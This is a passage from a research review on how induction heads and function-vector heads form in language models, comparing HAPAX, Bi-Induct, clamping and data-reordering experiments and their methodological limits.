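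But the overall lead of seven points probably overstates HAPAX's advantage. In a task with two labels, excluding the right one leaves all five examples with the wrong one, so a model trained to avoid repetition can succeed by elimination. In judging whether a passage is positive or negative, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples. The fairest comparisons are translation and word forms, where excluding the answer changed almost nothing. HAPAX was ahead on both, and formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model.

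These abilities also emerged at about the same time in both models. Two more pairs of runs with other seeds, and a pair with 2.8 billion weights, showed similar patterns. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also left out tokens that resembled a copyable one, dropped 52.5% of all positions and cut copying by 89%. That model scored only 10.9% on the standard tasks, but this is hard to interpret because the model had lost more than half of its training signal.

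### What the gap between early and late tokens measures

HAPAX also casts doubt on the measure that first linked induction heads to in-context learning, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This gap opened suddenly in the ordinary model, as it had in Olsson and colleagues' models. In the HAPAX model it never did, and eventually the later token had the higher loss. The HAPAX model got worse at using context by this measure, even as it learned new tasks from examples.

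A model that has learned not to copy should show a negative gap, because repeated text becomes more common later in a passage. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gap only on passages where copying could predict neither token, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The well-known jump therefore mostly reflects copying, and a researcher who used it to date in-context learning as a whole would be dating only one part of it.

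### What remains of the precursor conjecture

Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them still harmed its performance on tasks defined by examples. These heads therefore do not need an earlier period of strong copying. This rules out the strongest form of the precursor conjecture, according to which training builds function-vector heads out of induction heads.

A weaker version could still be true, in which function-vector heads developed from heads that had learned to find the right place but not to copy from it. HAPAX reduced prefix matching without eliminating it. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. The HAPAX loss would reward this, since a model has to find the earlier continuation before it can rule it out. To check, someone could trace the prefix-matching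 scores of the HAPAX model's function-vector heads through its checkpoints, which Şahin and colleagues saved every 100 steps.

Part of the remaining pattern may come from the random starting weights. At step 5,000, an early layer of the ordinary model contained heads that record the preceding token. Şahin and colleagues inserted that layer's output into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after the insertion were also among the top five in the fully trained model. The random starting weights seem to give some heads a slight tendency to match, which training can strengthen.

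An increase to 0.122 is small, and the inserted layer carried information besides the identity of the preceding token. But the result complicates the idea of an origin, because a head may have a weak tendency to match by chance before the first training step. The original function would then explain only why training strengthened that tendency.

The short runs are another reason for caution. Training of the billion-weight HAPAX model stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's Pythia models and long before those heads reached full strength. With longer training, suppressing copying might still limit how strong those heads can become.

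### More induction without better learning

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the converse, that extra practice at copying should improve in-context learning if induction heads drive it. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts strings of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again into the training text. In a second version the repeat runs backwards, and a third mixes the two. At the start of training, a string preceded about half of the natural passages, and this share declined steadily to zero. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and one billion weights, using the same amount of computation with the strings as without.

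In the two smaller sizes, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers closer to the input than in ordinary models. The study measured heads only at the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show that they formed sooner in training. At a billion weights, the ordinary model's peaks were higher and closer to the input, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity. The backward strings produced almost no heads that copy backwards at any size.

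The extra practice did not consistently help. On 14 standard tests, the average scores of the best Bi-Induct version and the ordinary model differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points at every size. But those averages were below 25%, and several of the tests offer four options, so a difference would have been hard to detect. On 19 simpler tasks defined by examples, the two kinds of training gave similar results in the smaller models, but the ordinary model was clearly best at a billion weights.

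Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer:

| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, forward copying | Change in accuracy without top induction heads, ordinary | The same, forward copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 21.8 | 25.8 | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 500 million | 16.0 | 17.9 | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | −19.5% | −14.5% |

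The ordinary models relied more on their top induction heads than the Bi-Induct models did, even at the sizes where Bi-Induct had produced more induction activity. Sabry and Belz suggest that Bi-Induct creates redundant heads that can substitute for one another. A structure can thus become easier to detect without the model relying on it more, so the date when it becomes detectable can differ from the date when the model comes to rely on it.

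The smallest models' figures are noisy, since ablating random heads in the ordinary one raised accuracy by 17.0%. The heads were also selected only by induction score, so some of the damage may come from losing function vectors. The strings also replaced natural text, and the higher perplexity suggests that this did some harm, which may have cancelled out some benefit from the extra induction.

### Finer control over when a circuit forms

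Clamping is more precise than removing or adding copying because it can isolate one part of a circuit. For example, a researcher could supply a perfect record of each preceding token from the first training step. If the induction head then forms almost at once, the lack of that record was delaying it. If the delay hardly changes, something else is causing most of it. Singh and co-workers used clamping this way in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) to study how the parts of an induction head affect its abrupt formation.

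As Şahin and colleagues describe it, Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) estimates how a model's internal structure responds to changes in its training data, then uses those estimates to choose a change that steers training towards a particular structure. In a language model with three million parameters, giving some tokens more or less weight in training could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads.

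If researchers can control when induction heads form, they can test whether another ability depends on them. They can make the heads form at five different times and see whether the ability shifts too. If it shifts by the same amount as the heads each time, it probably depends on them or on something else the reweighting changed. This is a stronger test than switching the heads on or off, and it doesn't have to damage the final model.

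Reordering the data disturbs training even less, because the model still trains on the same text. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for natural passages that help build an induction-like mechanism, which binds a token to its predecessor, matches a later occurrence, and carries the associated value forward. They scored each passage by its influence on the matching components, either while the mechanism was forming or after it had formed. Training on passages chosen during formation worked better, with perplexity 2.6% lower after 1.2 billion tokens.

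That result matters for working out a circuit's original function. The passages that most affect a finished circuit are not the best guide to the passages that build it, so a researcher who looks for a circuit's origin in the text it responds to now may pick the wrong text.

The order of the passages also mattered. In a model with 160 million weights, training worked better when passages that exercised the whole mechanism came before passages that concentrated on matching than when the researchers mixed the two groups or reversed their order. A model with 1.5 billion weights that began with 1.2 billion tokens of favourable passages reached the ordinary run's final performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But the researchers selected those passages for their effect on one mechanism, and the passages may also have taught the model other things.

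### Required routes and usual routes

HAPAX shows that models can learn tasks from examples without strong induction heads, but ordinary models may still rely on those heads to do it.

The two models seem to have relied on different circuits for the same ability. In the ordinary model, ablating just two of the heads that record the preceding token reduced accuracy almost to zero. In the HAPAX model, accuracy fell gradually as the researchers ablated more of them. The rising function-vector scores and falling induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt saw in individual heads may therefore reflect induction heads turning into function-vector heads during ordinary training, even though training can produce function-vector heads without that conversion.

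An intervention that does prevent an ability may have done so by changing something other than its target. The best safeguard is a control that causes similar disruption but leaves the target structure alone, like the random positions in the HAPAX experiment. The timing of an intervention can also mislead researchers. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues got their worst models when they lifted the penalty on grammatical attention in the middle of the transition around step 6,000. If they had tried only that timing, they could have attributed all the damage to the missing structure, when part of it came from changing the loss at a sensitive time.

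Another weakness of penalising attention patterns is that heads can avoid the penalty by reading from a neighbouring position, as Şahin and colleagues found. BERT's heads might have done something similar when Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues penalised attention between grammatically linked words, which could explain why the suppressed models retained so much grammatical ability. If so, the experiment would underestimate how much that ability depends on grammatical information, but it would still show that the ability benefits from the usual attention pattern.

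The compute needed for training limits how many of these doubts researchers can resolve. Each billion-weight HAPAX run took three days on eight data-centre chips, and the main comparison used one seed per condition. The two extra seeds ran on different hardware with a different numerical format. The BERT and Bi-Induct experiments used three seeds each. If 70% of runs develop an ability despite an intervention, all three runs in an experiment will develop it about a third of the time, and the researcher could easily conclude that the intervention never prevents it.
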